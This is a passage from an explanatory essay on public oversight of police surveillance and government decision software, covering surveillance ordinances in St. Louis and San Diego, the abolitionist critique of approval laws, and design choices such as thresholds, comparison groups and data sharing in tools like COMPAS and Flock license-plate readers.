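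The dispute returned under the next mayor, Tishaura Jones, who signed Executive Order 78 on February 23, 2024. The order set rules for how the police could use AI and surveillance technology and required them to report to the aldermen every year, according to the City of St. Louis' *Mayor Tishaura O. Jones Signs Executive Order on Surveillance Transparency and Accountability*. The police had to publish the report before the board's first hearing on their budget, according to the city's *Mayor Tishaura O. Jones Administration Releases First Report on the Use of Surveillance Technology*. Aldermen would therefore have the information when they decided on the police budget. However, the order left decisions about adopting new technology to the police and the public safety department, Malone reported in *St. Louis Mayor, Board of Aldermen at odds over red light camera, surveillance policy*.

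Megan Green, the board's president, said that the order "simply requests compliance from departments" and repeated rules that the police already had to follow. St. Louis Public Radio's *Mayor's order on St. Louis police surveillance tools puts her at odds with aldermen* (2024) reported that Green and her allies wanted the board to approve or reject each technology after a public hearing. They pointed out that Jones had supported such a bill.

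The aldermen had leverage because Jones also wanted them to allow automated traffic cameras. One alderman suggested that the board wouldn't consider the cameras until it had passed the surveillance bill, according to Riverfront Times' *Aldermanic bill on police surveillance goes beyond mayor's order*. The board passed the bill 13 to 2 on April 15, 2024, as City of St. Louis' *Board Bill Number 185 Votes In Session 2023-2024* (2024) records.

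Defenders of ordinary oversight could find some support in this, since elected legislators got the control they wanted through ordinary political bargaining. But it took them years, and they wanted a process the city didn't already have.

The mayor's argument depends on whether voters can hold a mayor accountable for choices about technology. A mayoral election also covers crime, taxes and trash collection, and a resident can't vote against one camera contract while supporting everything else the mayor did. Aldermen face the same kind of election, so moving the decision to them doesn't solve this problem. The bill adds a hearing before the police use the technology, where officials have to defend it and residents can object. An executive order could provide for hearings too, though the next mayor could cancel it.

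### What review costs

A city might like the idea of public review but doubt that it can afford it. San Diego's council held a first reading of its surveillance technology ordinance in November 2020, and one member asked for a cost estimate. The San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst responded in *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022).

Under the proposed process, staff would hold a community meeting about each technology in every council district where the city planned to put it. They would write a use policy (rules on who may use the tool, for what purpose, and how the city keeps and shares the data) and a surveillance impact report describing the tool's costs and likely effects on rights. A Privacy Advisory Board would review both documents and make a recommendation, and the council would vote. Staff would then report on the technology every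 year.

The city also had one year to put every technology it already used through a similar process. Departments had listed about 400 technologies, more than half of them at the police department. To finish in time, the council would have had to approve more than 30 a month. But nobody had yet cleaned up the list, which contained duplicate entries for things like Zoom and internet search engines.

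| Cost | The analysts' estimate |
|---|---|
| New staff for the police and the City Attorney's Office | One or two positions, at $100,000 to $150,000 each |
| A program manager to oversee compliance | $162,000, already in the budget |
| Lawsuits over violations | No total; a successful plaintiff would get at least $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever was greater, plus legal fees |
| Consultants to study effects on particular groups | No estimate |
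| Replacing tools that failed to win approval | No estimate, but "could be significant" |

Even if the police and the City Attorney's Office each hired two people at the highest rate, the staff costs in the table would total only about $762,000 a year. The analysts thought most other departments could absorb the extra work. The costs they couldn't estimate might be larger. For instance, the city might have to hire guards if the council rejected a building's security cameras.

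Much of the burden came from the ordinance's broad definition of surveillance technology. The analysts suggested that San Diego combine community meetings and annual reports, and let the council exempt harmless tools such as Zoom from annual reporting. These changes could give a city more time to review facial recognition.

Police have objected to the time an ordinance would take as well as the money. Fidler and Liu studied five cities where proposals had stalled. They found that the Miami Beach police and the St. Louis mayor's office had both complained of high costs, including "thousands of man hours". Police in Hartford and Ann Arbor said that an ordinance could make it harder to fight crime. The Miami Beach police sent their city commission a memo opposing the proposal in July 2017, and the proposal never appeared on the agenda again.

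Federal agencies made a similar efficiency argument when they dropped their commitments to notice and comment in 2025 and 2026, although the Small Business Administration expected to save very little.

Whether review costs too much depends partly on how many bad purchases it prevents, and nobody in San Diego estimated that. The budget analysts had been asked only about costs, though they acknowledged that supporters expected better protection of civil rights. Buying without review can also waste money, as it did with the Seattle police's drone. A delay of a few months might matter a great deal for a tool police need in a current investigation, but very little for a camera network that takes years to build.

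### Doubts about wider participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) rejects calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation doesn't meet any real demand for legitimacy and largely duplicates existing institutions. It also takes a lot of time and money, which he thinks creates injustices of its own. Someone with two jobs, for example, will find it harder to attend a hearing than a retiree.

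Himmelreich also calls wider participation "morally myopic" and expects it to create new moral problems. He doesn't think it is the right response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. If software treats a minority unfairly, a majority vote won't necessarily help, because the majority may be happy with the software. Something similar could happen with surveillance. When Hartford held a public hearing on its proposed ordinance in 2018, a dozen residents came to oppose it and ask for more police cameras, according to Fidler and Liu. That is too few people to represent a city, but it shows that advocates of public hearings can't assume attendees will want less surveillance.

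Some supporters of participation accept part of this case. *Power to the People?* (2022) defends participation as a useful way to develop AI responsibly, but argues that exercises run by companies or parallel institutions cannot replace democratic politics, and that some decisions belong with legislatures and the law.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight common arguments against democratizing AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They accept that democratization may have real drawbacks and object mainly to people dismissing it too early.

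Himmelreich wants to improve "the democratic quality of the administrative and executive elements" of government. A law that makes an elected council vote on a government purchase could do that without creating a new body. His objections apply less directly to such a law than to citizens' juries and community control boards, which are appointed bodies of residents or outside experts that review government technology.

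People can also check his claim about duplication by looking at whether existing institutions examine these purchases. Oakland's council already had the power to question the Domain Awareness Center in 2010 and didn't use it, and a second vote like that would have been redundant, as he claims.

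## The case for public approval, and the case for refusing the tools

Many people who agree that police make policy by buying equipment also think ordinary oversight has failed, but they disagree about the remedy. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) want elected councils to debate each surveillance tool in public and vote on it before the police get it. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a volunteer group from the Skid Row neighborhood of Los Angeles, thinks these votes make harmful tools harder to get rid of and wants governments to ban the tools instead.

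### Approval before the purchase

The ACLU began its Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) campaign in 2016. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* lists 17 national partners, including the NAACP and the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants a weaker federal government. Groups this different could agree on who should decide about surveillance without agreeing on how much to allow.

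The ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) would require a public hearing and a council vote before a city agency acquires or borrows a surveillance tool, or applies for a grant to pay for one. Under the bill, Seattle's police would have needed a vote on the drone itself, even though federal money paid for it. The ACLU's statement of principles for the campaign, *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* (2017), also calls for a new vote when an agency wants to use an existing tool in a new way.

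EFF stresses that a council can refuse, and thinks refusal "will often be the best answer" for tools such as facial recognition. It worries that councils will become "mere rubber stamps", so it wants them to follow a strict standard like Oakland's. Oakland's council may approve a tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs, the proposal protects civil rights, and no alternative that is less expensive or less harmful to liberty would do the job.

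In *Democratic Policing*, Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015) make a broader argument that covers Tasers and SWAT teams as well as surveillance. They point out that Florida has few laws on when police may search without a warrant, but has official rules for telling a Murcott Honey tangerine from a tangelo. Most police departments work under old, general instructions to enforce the law. Friedman and Ponomarenko think these instructions give the weakest authority for programs that watch or search people without suspecting anyone in particular, and for technologies that legislators couldn't have foreseen. License-plate readers fit both descriptions.

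Friedman and Ponomarenko would accept a council vote, a regulation that the police department writes after taking public comments, or some other process that gives residents a say. The *APT Act*, a model law from the Policing Project, which Friedman founded, lets either the council or a committee approve new police technology.

### What courts can't do afterward

American courts mostly review police work after the fact, when a defendant asks a judge to exclude evidence or someone sues. Friedman and Ponomarenko argue that little police work gets reviewed this way. Most people whom the police frisk or whose data they collect never sue, because a lawsuit takes too much time and money. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused to let a man whom Los Angeles police had put in a chokehold seek an order against the practice, because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again. In 2013 it turned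 away people challenging National Security Agency surveillance because they couldn't prove that the agency was collecting their communications. Even when plaintiffs win, cities often pay the damages without changing what their police do.

Surveillance technology makes the problem worse. Judges are used to asking whether an officer had good reason to suspect a particular person, but a camera network records everyone who passes. If the recording doesn't legally count as a "search", the constitutional limits on searches don't apply, and a judge may have no basis for reviewing it.

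Friedman and Ponomarenko would want prior approval even if lawsuits were cheap and easy to win. A court can decide whether a tool is constitutional, but not whether it works, is worth the money or could be replaced by something less intrusive. In 1990 the Supreme Court upheld drunk-driving checkpoints, reasoning that politically accountable officials should choose among reasonable methods of policing, but it then deferred to the police. Friedman and Ponomarenko call the Court "exactly half right" because they agree that judges shouldn't make that choice but don't think the police should make it alone either.

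They still see a use for courts. Judges could refuse to defer to police practices that nobody had authorized, and reject justifications that government lawyers come up with only after someone sues. That would give police a reason to seek approval first.

### Why local bodies

The United States has nearly 18,000 police agencies, and the median local department has eight full-time officers. Few agencies could run a federal-style rulemaking. But Friedman and Ponomarenko point out that local governments are already used to hearing from residents. All fifty states have open-meeting laws, and the Chicago suburb of Park Ridge has 23 commissions and task forces, including ones for liquor licenses and historic buildings. Small towns could also copy model rules instead of writing their own.

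Los Angeles is an example of local review. Its police answer to the Board of Police Commissioners, which has five civilian members. When the department acquired two drones, the board said it would keep them locked up until it had held community hearings and written a policy.

In *Privacy Localism*, Rubinstein (2018) adds that federal and state law give people little protection from surveillance in public places, and that cities can fill this gap and try different rules. Rubinstein concedes that most cities have less money and expertise than state and federal governments, and that states can override local laws, but thinks cities have enough power to regulate their own police.

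Local politics could also favor the police, whose unions are often powerful. Friedman and Ponomarenko respond that the police would at least have to defend their rules against opposing arguments, and that the rules probably wouldn't get worse. They also hope to hear from people who live with heavy policing. In Chicago, attendance at routine meetings between police and residents was highest in mostly Black, poorer and higher-crime areas. That is some evidence against Himmelreich's worry that participation favors people with time to spare, although attending a neighborhood meeting is easier than taking part in a technical review of software.

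Friedman and Ponomarenko expect the police to benefit too. They cite research finding that people are more likely to obey the law and cooperate with officers they see as legitimate. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* similarly describes the goal as making police get "community buy-in" before they acquire new technology. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition objects to these laws largely because it thinks they will produce that buy-in.

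### The legitimation objection

Santa Clara County, California, passed the first of these ordinances in June 2016. A month later, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *An Appeal to Advocates* (2016) warned that the ordinance "acknowledges, legitimizes and fuels" surveillance. Opponents can say that nobody agreed to a tool the police bought on their own, but after a hearing and a vote, the police can answer that the community did. The coalition expects tools to become harder to abolish once the approval process is part of police routine.

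The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition also thinks approval procedures use up opponents' effort. Its *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020) calls these procedures "surveillance bureaucracy". The police decide what to propose and write the documents that everyone else has to discuss. People who might have organized against a tool spend their time commenting on how long the police should keep its data. CounterPunch's *Police Bureaucracy and Abolition* (2020) compares this to earlier reforms of political spying, which produced a special federal surveillance court and guidelines for New York's police instead of ending the spying.

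The coalition has acted on these beliefs. In 2017, it and other groups pressured the ACLU and its allies into withdrawing a proposed ordinance for Los Angeles. The next year it fought SB 1186, a failed California bill that would have required sheriffs to get county boards' approval in public before acquiring surveillance technology. According to *California County Oversight of Use Policies For Surveillance Technology*, law enforcement groups also opposed the bill, arguing that it conflicted with a state law on county boards.

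The coalition's best evidence that police can accept these laws comes from public records. In 2015 an ACLU official in Los Angeles sent a draft surveillance law to a deputy police chief and asked for concerns and suggestions. The coalition says that groups in heavily policed neighborhoods saw the proposal only later, when the ACLU wanted their endorsement. Consulting an agency about a law that will bind it is normal, but a campaign for "community control" looks less convincing if the community sees the draft after the police do. In the LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the coalition quotes Brian Hofer, who runs a surveillance reform group, telling Los Angeles police that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under the model he recommended.

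The coalition prefers campaigns to end particular programs. One target was Operation LASER, in which Los Angeles police scored people on how likely they were to commit crimes. A fifth of the people police labeled "chronic offenders" had never been arrested or had any contact with police. Nearly half of the people the program targeted were Black, though Black people make up less than a tenth of the city's residents. The department ended LASER in 2019 and another predictive program, PredPol, in April 2020. The coalition credits its own organizing for these decisions. Knock LA's *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition Leads the Charge to End LAPD Collaborations* (2026) reports that the coalition was still campaigning this way in March 2026, when it demanded that the department stop working with the license-plate reader company Flock Safety.

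But ending a program doesn't always end the practice. In the month that Los Angeles dropped PredPol, its police announced a program called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. The coalition considers this the same kind of policing under a friendlier name. If so, police can adapt to a successful campaign against a tool, just as they can adapt to an approval process.

In *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*, Khan and White doubt that hearings give opponents any real power. Khan founded the coalition, and White runs another Los Angeles community group. They report that over 98 percent of people who commented on the city police's facial recognition proposal in January 2021 opposed it, but the department adopted it anyway. This is good evidence that officials can ignore comments, but weaker evidence about laws that require a council vote, because Los Angeles had no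 such law.

Khan and White also reject surveillance even when most people support it. They note that a large majority of white Americans once approved of racial segregation, which didn't make it just. Holding a fair hearing before a council vote would not resolve this objection.

### Using the laws to abolish the tools

Vincent Southerland, a law professor at New York University, agrees with the coalition about the goal but not about the laws. In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, Southerland accepts that an official process can give surveillance "a patina of legitimacy" and says that the laws as written aren't abolitionist. But more than 20 places already have them, and Southerland thinks people can't change an institution without engaging with it. Southerland therefore wants opponents to use the laws as a "ratchet" to move step by step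 toward abolition.

Abolitionists try to avoid reforms that make policing more acceptable while leaving its power intact, and support "non-reformist reforms", which reduce the police's money, tools or reach. Southerland thinks a surveillance ordinance could do either, depending on how people use it. Opponents could cite a tool's reported cost when arguing that the city should spend the money on housing. They could use each annual review to try to end the tool's use, push for shorter data storage, or sue when police break the rules. They could also use what the police disclose to build support for a ban.

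Public anger can get a police tool withdrawn within months. New York's police acquired a robot dog in August 2020 and gave it up the following April after an outcry. Southerland doubts this would have happened without that summer's protests against police violence. No council had to vote on the robot, so the episode is better evidence for Southerland's belief in public pressure than for approval laws.

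Southerland would also change the laws. Most ordinances ask councils to weigh a tool's benefits against its costs, which Southerland thinks favors approval because people tend to assume that police technology makes them safer. Southerland would instead have the law presume that a city won't buy the tool, and would give community boards real powers, such as a veto. Public defenders could also take part in reviews, because they represent many of the people whom police watch, they know the technology, and their job already pits them against the police. Southerland acknowledges that public defenders are also badly overworked.

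San Diego is Southerland's main example of how to do this. Organizers there spent two years fighting a plan to put cameras on thousands of streetlights. Fiscal conservatives disliked the cost, about $30 million over a decade, while liberals liked the idea of an independent board and civil rights review. More radical groups wanted an ordinance because they couldn't oppose technology they didn't know about. Together they stopped the project and won the ordinance whose costs the city's budget analysts later examined. EFF reports that the council has since cut many of the ordinance's transparency provisions, so gains won this way can be reversed.

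Southerland and the coalition disagree about whether working within the process helps or hurts the campaign for bans. Southerland found that all four cities in the study (Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco) had also barred at least one technology. So opponents can evidently still win bans where the process exists, though the same cities might have passed more without it.

Neither says much about residents who want more surveillance. Southerland does mention the legal scholar Bennett Capers, who argues that more surveillance could help neighborhoods where police solve too few crimes. If many residents there agree with Capers, a ban would overrule some of the people it is meant to protect.

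### When the public says yes

Suppose a city's police ask for license-plate readers and describe them accurately. Residents from every neighborhood attend the hearings. The council cuts the storage period from a year to thirty days, explains its reasons and approves the purchase.

Friedman and Ponomarenko would probably call this a success even if they would have voted no, because they think American government requires public accountability whatever the outcome. EFF supports these laws partly because it expects councils to refuse many requests, so it would want to know whether this council had applied a strict standard. Khan and White would call it a failure, and the coalition might think the city worse off than if police had bought the readers quietly. Southerland would also count the purchase as a loss, but perhaps a useful one if opponents gained new allies and better information for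 the next annual review.

The two camps therefore need different evidence. Proof that councils hold informed debates and attach sensible conditions would support the reformers. Abolitionists could accept that proof and still object, because they would want to know whether police ended up with fewer tools and less power over people.

The case for refusal is also stronger for some tools than for others. A city can go without license plate readers, but Arkansas has to divide up home-care hours somehow. If it bans the formula, it has to give the decision back to nurses or find another method. Someone who wants to ban benefits software therefore has to show that the alternative would treat people better.

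Four measures cover most of what the two camps care about:

| Measure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether officials and residents learned what a tool does, and what choices it involves, before the government bought it |
| Changed terms | Differences between what the agency proposed and what it got, such as a shorter storage period or fewer permitted uses |
| Refusals | Tools that a government rejected, banned or stopped using |
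| Effects on people | Changes in wrongful stops, denied benefits, solved crimes and other results, and in who experiences them |

Both reformers and the coalition want information about police surveillance. The coalition's demands include full disclosure of past surveillance, but it distrusts reports that police write about themselves, so a report's accuracy matters more than its length. New conditions on how police use a tool matter most to reformers, provided the police obey them. The coalition might think the same conditions make a bad tool more respectable.

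Refusals matter most to abolitionists, but they are hard to count. Police may drop a plan because they expect to lose the vote, and that leaves no record. A council that approves everything might be approving proposals without scrutiny, or it might see only those that the police have already improved. A refused tool can also come back under another name, so it helps to check what the agency bought next.

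Effects on people are the hardest to measure because crime and policing change for many reasons. The best evidence would come from comparing similar places with and without a review process. The same comparison could test the legitimation objection by showing whether tools last longer once a council has approved them. The coalition has examples but no such comparison. Researchers could also test Friedman and Ponomarenko's expectation that public approval makes residents more willing to cooperate with police, though the coalition would see a positive result as confirming its objection.

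## Which value choices a purchase settles

A council can debate the choices built into a product only if somebody knows what they are. Mulligan and Bamberger find that designers of a decision system make policy when they choose what the system looks for, which measurable outcome stands in for the agency's goal, which statistical model it uses, which data it learns from, and how staff have to treat its output. Surveillance tools also involve choices about how long police keep the data and who else can search it.

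A purchase settles some value choices more firmly than others. A city can't change the data a vendor used to train its product, but it can often change a cutoff or a sharing setting if someone on its staff knows the setting exists.

### What the system looks for

In March 2002 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) told three Somali-owned groceries in Seattle that they could no longer accept food stamps. The department suspected them of giving customers cash for their benefits. Its evidence came from software that searched records of purchases made with food-stamp debit cards. According to The Seattle Times' *USDA disqualifies three Somalian markets from accepting federal food stamps* (2002), one store had made sales of several hundred dollars, while the average sale at that type of market in Washington was $13.83. Some totals were whole-dollar amounts. Several households had made large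 purchases within minutes of each other, although the store had only one cash register.

The grocers said that many families came once a month, sometimes sharing a car, and phoned ahead to ask for a certain dollar amount of beef or goat. The totals were therefore round, and the orders were ready when the families arrived. Davila reported in *Public's questions leave bitter taste for Seattle's small Somalian community* that the USDA lifted the ban for two of the three stores after concluding that the shopping patterns reflected cultural practices.

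Mulligan and Bamberger blame the software's assumption that fraud looks the same at every store. The USDA could have used separate models for stores with different kinds of customers, but then it might have had to sort stores by their customers' religion or national origin. Many people would also find that objectionable, and statistics can't determine which approach is worse.

The software may not have singled out these stores by itself. In Densho's *Pramila Jaypal Interview II* (2004), Pramila Jayapal, who ran a Seattle group that campaigned for the grocers, said that seven halal groceries around the country had received the same letter, and that all seven stood next to money-transfer businesses that federal agents had raided. She thought officials suspected the stores of links to terrorism. The USDA denied targeting Somali businesses and said its investigations began with transaction records.

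If Jayapal was right, officials picked the stores first and used the software to justify their choice. The software's definition of suspicious shopping would still have mattered, because it let them treat a monthly grocery trip as evidence of fraud.

The USDA was still flagging stores this way fifteen years later, using ALERT, a system it had commissioned. The Intercept's *How an Algorithm Kicks Small Businesses Out of the Food Stamps Program* (2018) describes a New York grocer, Porfirio Mejia, who let regular customers run up a tab and pay it off when their benefits arrived. The large payments triggered a flag, and the USDA permanently banned the store. Mejia had broken a rule against selling on credit, but denied trading food stamps for cash. In 2017, a USDA analyst who had worked with ALERT for more than a decade testified that they had no idea who originally set its parameters for flagging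 transactions, so even a full public hearing that year might not have uncovered the reasons for them.

### The outcome that stands in for the goal

An agency often can't measure what it cares about, so designers have to pick something it can measure. Judges want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but nobody has a record of every crime, so developers of risk scores use new arrests instead. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research finding that police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same behavior. A score that predicts arrests will therefore partly predict how police enforce the law.

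Other outcomes the software could predict also have problems. Convictions would leave out arrests that prosecutors couldn't support, but also crimes they chose not to pursue. Arrests for violent crime are closer to what most people fear, but they are rarer, so the software would have fewer examples to learn from. A state could reasonably choose any of these outcomes, and its choice would change who gets a high score.

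When someone calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be in danger, a worker has to decide whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the worker a risk score. *AI Mismatches* (2025) explains that the tool estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years.

A foster care placement records what officials did, which may differ from what happened to the child. A child whose abuse nobody discovered counts as a good outcome, and a child the county rescued looks the same in the data as one it removed needlessly. Still, the county can't train software on abuse that nobody recorded, and a placement is at least a serious event that officials document consistently.

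The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* notes that the law requires the county to investigate allegations that include abuse or severe neglect, so workers don't use the tool to screen those calls. They use it for less severe neglect allegations, where the law lets the county choose whether to investigate. The audit therefore treats the tool's design choices as policy decisions.

Allegheny was unusually open with Brauneis and Goodman about its algorithm, but a county can disclose its choices without having involved the public in making them. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined 22 documents about technology in Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland. They conclude that Allegheny closed off important options during procurement and design, before it began engaging the community. Their method can show when officials asked for comments, but not whether residents would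 have chosen a different outcome if asked earlier.

### Models, comparison groups and training data

PredPol, the predictive policing program that Los Angeles dropped in 2020, used a model that seismologists developed for earthquakes. The model divides crimes into background events and "aftershocks" that an earlier crime sets off, and assumes that aftershocks become less likely with time and distance. Mulligan and Bamberger object that crime needn't behave this way, and that different crimes may not have the same aftershocks.

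Choosing a predictive policing model is partly a technical decision and partly a policy decision. Researchers can test whether a model developed for earthquakes predicts burglaries better than a simple map of last year's burglaries. Testing can't settle whether a city should send its patrols after burglary or wage theft, or whether it should count crimes that residents are afraid to report.

The choice of comparison group is easier to recognize as a value choice. COMPAS can rank a defendant against other people, and the same answers could produce a different rank depending on who those people are. The vendor's manual offered eight groups: men in prison or on parole, men in jail, men on probation, all men, and the same four for women.

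Eric Loomis argued that COMPAS treated being male as a cause of crime, while Wisconsin said gender only determined the comparison group. Loomis's expert witness couldn't resolve this. According to the state's filing, *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016), the expert believed the software considered gender but didn't know how, or how much weight it gave each factor.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis without finding out how the risk assessment tool used gender. It reasoned that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, so using gender "promotes accuracy" and helps defendants too. It also found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on gender.

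That reasoning left open the harder question of whether using gender violates equal protection, the usual basis for challenging laws that treat the sexes differently. Loomis had argued only that the sentence violated due process. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, even though the state had statistics on young men's drinking. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude from such cases that accuracy alone can't justify using gender.

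They also think Wisconsin left the decision about gender to the vendor. But if the state described its practice correctly, the corrections department may have selected the comparison group from the vendor's list. An official could then have chosen the group deliberately or accepted the software's default setting.

Wisconsin also compared its defendants with a national sample. A report to the state had stressed the need to test COMPAS on Wisconsin's own population, but the state hadn't done so by the time of the ruling. Results from other states were mixed. In 2007, reviewers in California advised against using COMPAS on individuals. A 2010 California study found it reliable overall, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. A 2012 New York study found that the scale for repeat offending had "satisfactory predictive accuracy".

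The 2007 reviewers also found that the data behind the product left out eight groups of California prisoners who might have greater needs, including some with mental health classifications, and relied largely on what offenders reported about themselves. A customer can't fix this by changing a setting, but it can commission a local study, buy another product or ask the vendor to retrain the software.

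### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a state receives 100,000 claims for unemployment benefits, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Software scores every claim, and the state sets a decision threshold, the score above which the software flags a claim.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 600 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 400 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 990 |
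| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 8% | 38% |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 90% | 98.6% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 300 more frauds and wrongly flags 8,910 more people, or about 30 for each extra fraud caught.

A council could not learn from a contract price or a feature list what share of the people flagged for fraud would be honest. If about 1 percent of claims are fraudulent, a vendor could truthfully advertise that the software's low setting catches 90 percent of fraud and is 90 percent accurate, even though about 92 percent of the people it flagged would be honest. Accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is this rare, because software that flagged nobody would be right about 99 percent of claims.

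Whether the extra frauds caught are worth the wrongful flags depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a clerk spends two minutes checking a record and the claimant never hears about it, the low threshold might be sensible. If the state stops payments until claimants prove their innocence, the low threshold would cut off 30 honest people for each additional fraud it catches. The number of investigators matters too. The low threshold produces 10,800 cases and the high one 1,590, so an agency that can investigate only 2,000 may have little choice but to use the high one.

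Vendors often supply a default threshold. Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, came with a confidence threshold of 80 percent for matching faces. ACLU researchers kept that setting when they compared photos of members of Congress with a database of arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and a disproportionate number of the errors involved African American and Latino members. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of 99 percent for many law enforcement uses.

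A police department could have followed that advice without renegotiating its contract. The purchase therefore didn't commit the department to 80 percent, but someone had to read the manual and change the number.

### How staff must treat the output

A score has little effect until an agency tells its staff what to do with it. Michigan went to one extreme in 2013 with MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims. Gilman reports that over two years it accused more than 40,000 people of fraud without any human involvement and demanded repayment.

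Human involvement may change less than it seems. The USDA told The Intercept that its staff, not ALERT, decide whether to investigate a store. But a USDA section chief testified that the investigations rely mainly on ALERT's data, and that more than 95 percent of flagged stores referred to the chief's office received a letter accusing them of violations. Nationally, store owners asked for 1,283 administrative reviews in 2017 and won 20. Most of the accusations may have been right, or small grocers may not keep the itemized receipts they need to prove them wrong.

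Allegheny's hotline workers can disagree with their tool, although *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that county guidelines strongly encourage them to investigate the highest-scoring calls. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes two studies of how workers used the tool. One found that they knew so little about it that they made a game of figuring it out. The other found that the tool's predictions would have produced racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding its mistakes.

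Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in which calls the county investigated. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in outcomes for people affected by a new policy with the change for others. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped build the tool, so they had a stake in the result.

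Both findings can be true. The tool on its own might be more biased than workers who use it with discretion, while those workers do better with it than they did without it. If so, requiring workers to follow the score could undo the benefit, even though the county would have bought the same software.

Agencies don't always write these rules themselves. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a New Jersey statute to show that the law can require judges to explain on the record why they departed from a risk score. Such a requirement encourages judges to follow the score, because explanations take time and a judge who overrides it will look bad if the defendant commits another crime.

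In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court wrote its own rules for COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report that includes a score must warn judges that the scoring method is secret, that no study has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that there are concerns about racial bias. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that judges have the expertise to know what these warnings mean in practice.

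The court publicly made and explained these rules years after the state began using the software. The purchase had left this choice open, which supports Coglianese and Lehr's view that officials can control how they use an algorithm. But the court could only approve the software's use of gender, not write further rules about it, because the court didn't know how the software used gender.

### How long police keep data, and who can search them

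Police who buy license-plate readers have to decide how long to keep the records. Longer storage helps when a victim reports a crime late or detectives identify a suspect months afterward. It also lets police reconstruct where people have been. If a city's cameras record 100,000 plates a day, police will hold 3 million records if they keep them for thirty days and 36.5 million if they keep them for a year. Most of those records will be about people who aren't suspected of anything.

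A council may struggle to learn what police can do with those records. *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (Marlow and Stanley, 2026) describes an April 2026 meeting in Oshkosh, Wisconsin. A council member asked whether a system from Flock Safety, a leading seller of plate readers, could produce heat maps showing where a vehicle had been. Flock's security chief said the system did not create "a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement". Marlow and Stanley, who work for the ACLU, say this was false. If they are right, the council was misinformed even though its member had asked directly in public.

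Data sharing has caused a larger dispute. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police around the country were searching Flock's network for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had no formal contract with Flock. The company had cameras in more than 5,000 communities, many of which had bought them to solve crimes such as carjackings.

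The searches depended on a setting called national lookup, which lets agencies elsewhere search a department's data. Flock told a US senator that 75 percent of its police customers had enrolled, according to the ACLU. In Virginia, outside agencies searched drivers' histories more than 7 million times in a year, and about 3,000 of those searches, or roughly one in 2,300, related to immigration. A department could therefore have thought of the setting as a tool for ordinary police work, though the low proportion would matter less to someone ICE found through one of the immigration searches.

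Police in Renton, Washington, said they had never meant to share data with immigration authorities. In an interview on New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), the deputy chief denied that the department had clicked a box to give federal agencies access. A Flock spokesperson said the company had never opted an agency into sharing that the agency hadn't chosen. Both statements could be true if Renton turned on national lookup without realizing that federal agencies could use it.

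Flock's response makes that explanation plausible. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Flock Safety promised to stop adding federal users to statewide or nationwide lookup, to label federal agencies clearly in the system, and to correct the record where it had "inadvertently provided incomplete information".

Flock Safety has argued that sharing data is "a local decision" because some places want their police to help with immigration enforcement and others forbid it. By 2026 the company was telling the public that federal sharing was off by default and that communities controlled it (*Does Flock Share Data With ICE?*, 2026). That August, Rankin and Lauer reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) that the company's chief executive had said cities could now block outside searches tied to immigration.

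These changes gave cities more control, but they show how much the vendor decides. In about a year, Flock changed who could join the lookup network and which searches a city could block. A council that approved the cameras in 2024 would have voted on a product with different options.

The sharing menu also doesn't cover every route to federal agencies. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) explains that many departments let Flock compare each plate with FBI lists of wanted vehicles, and that one list targets immigrants for ICE. A department that blocks every outside search may still have that comparison turned on.

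The contract may matter more than the settings the police choose. According to Ban the Cams' *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (2025), an ACLU investigation found that Flock's default contract lets the company share data with federal agencies even when the local police opt out. A council member who read the contract could have spotted that clause and asked Flock to remove it.

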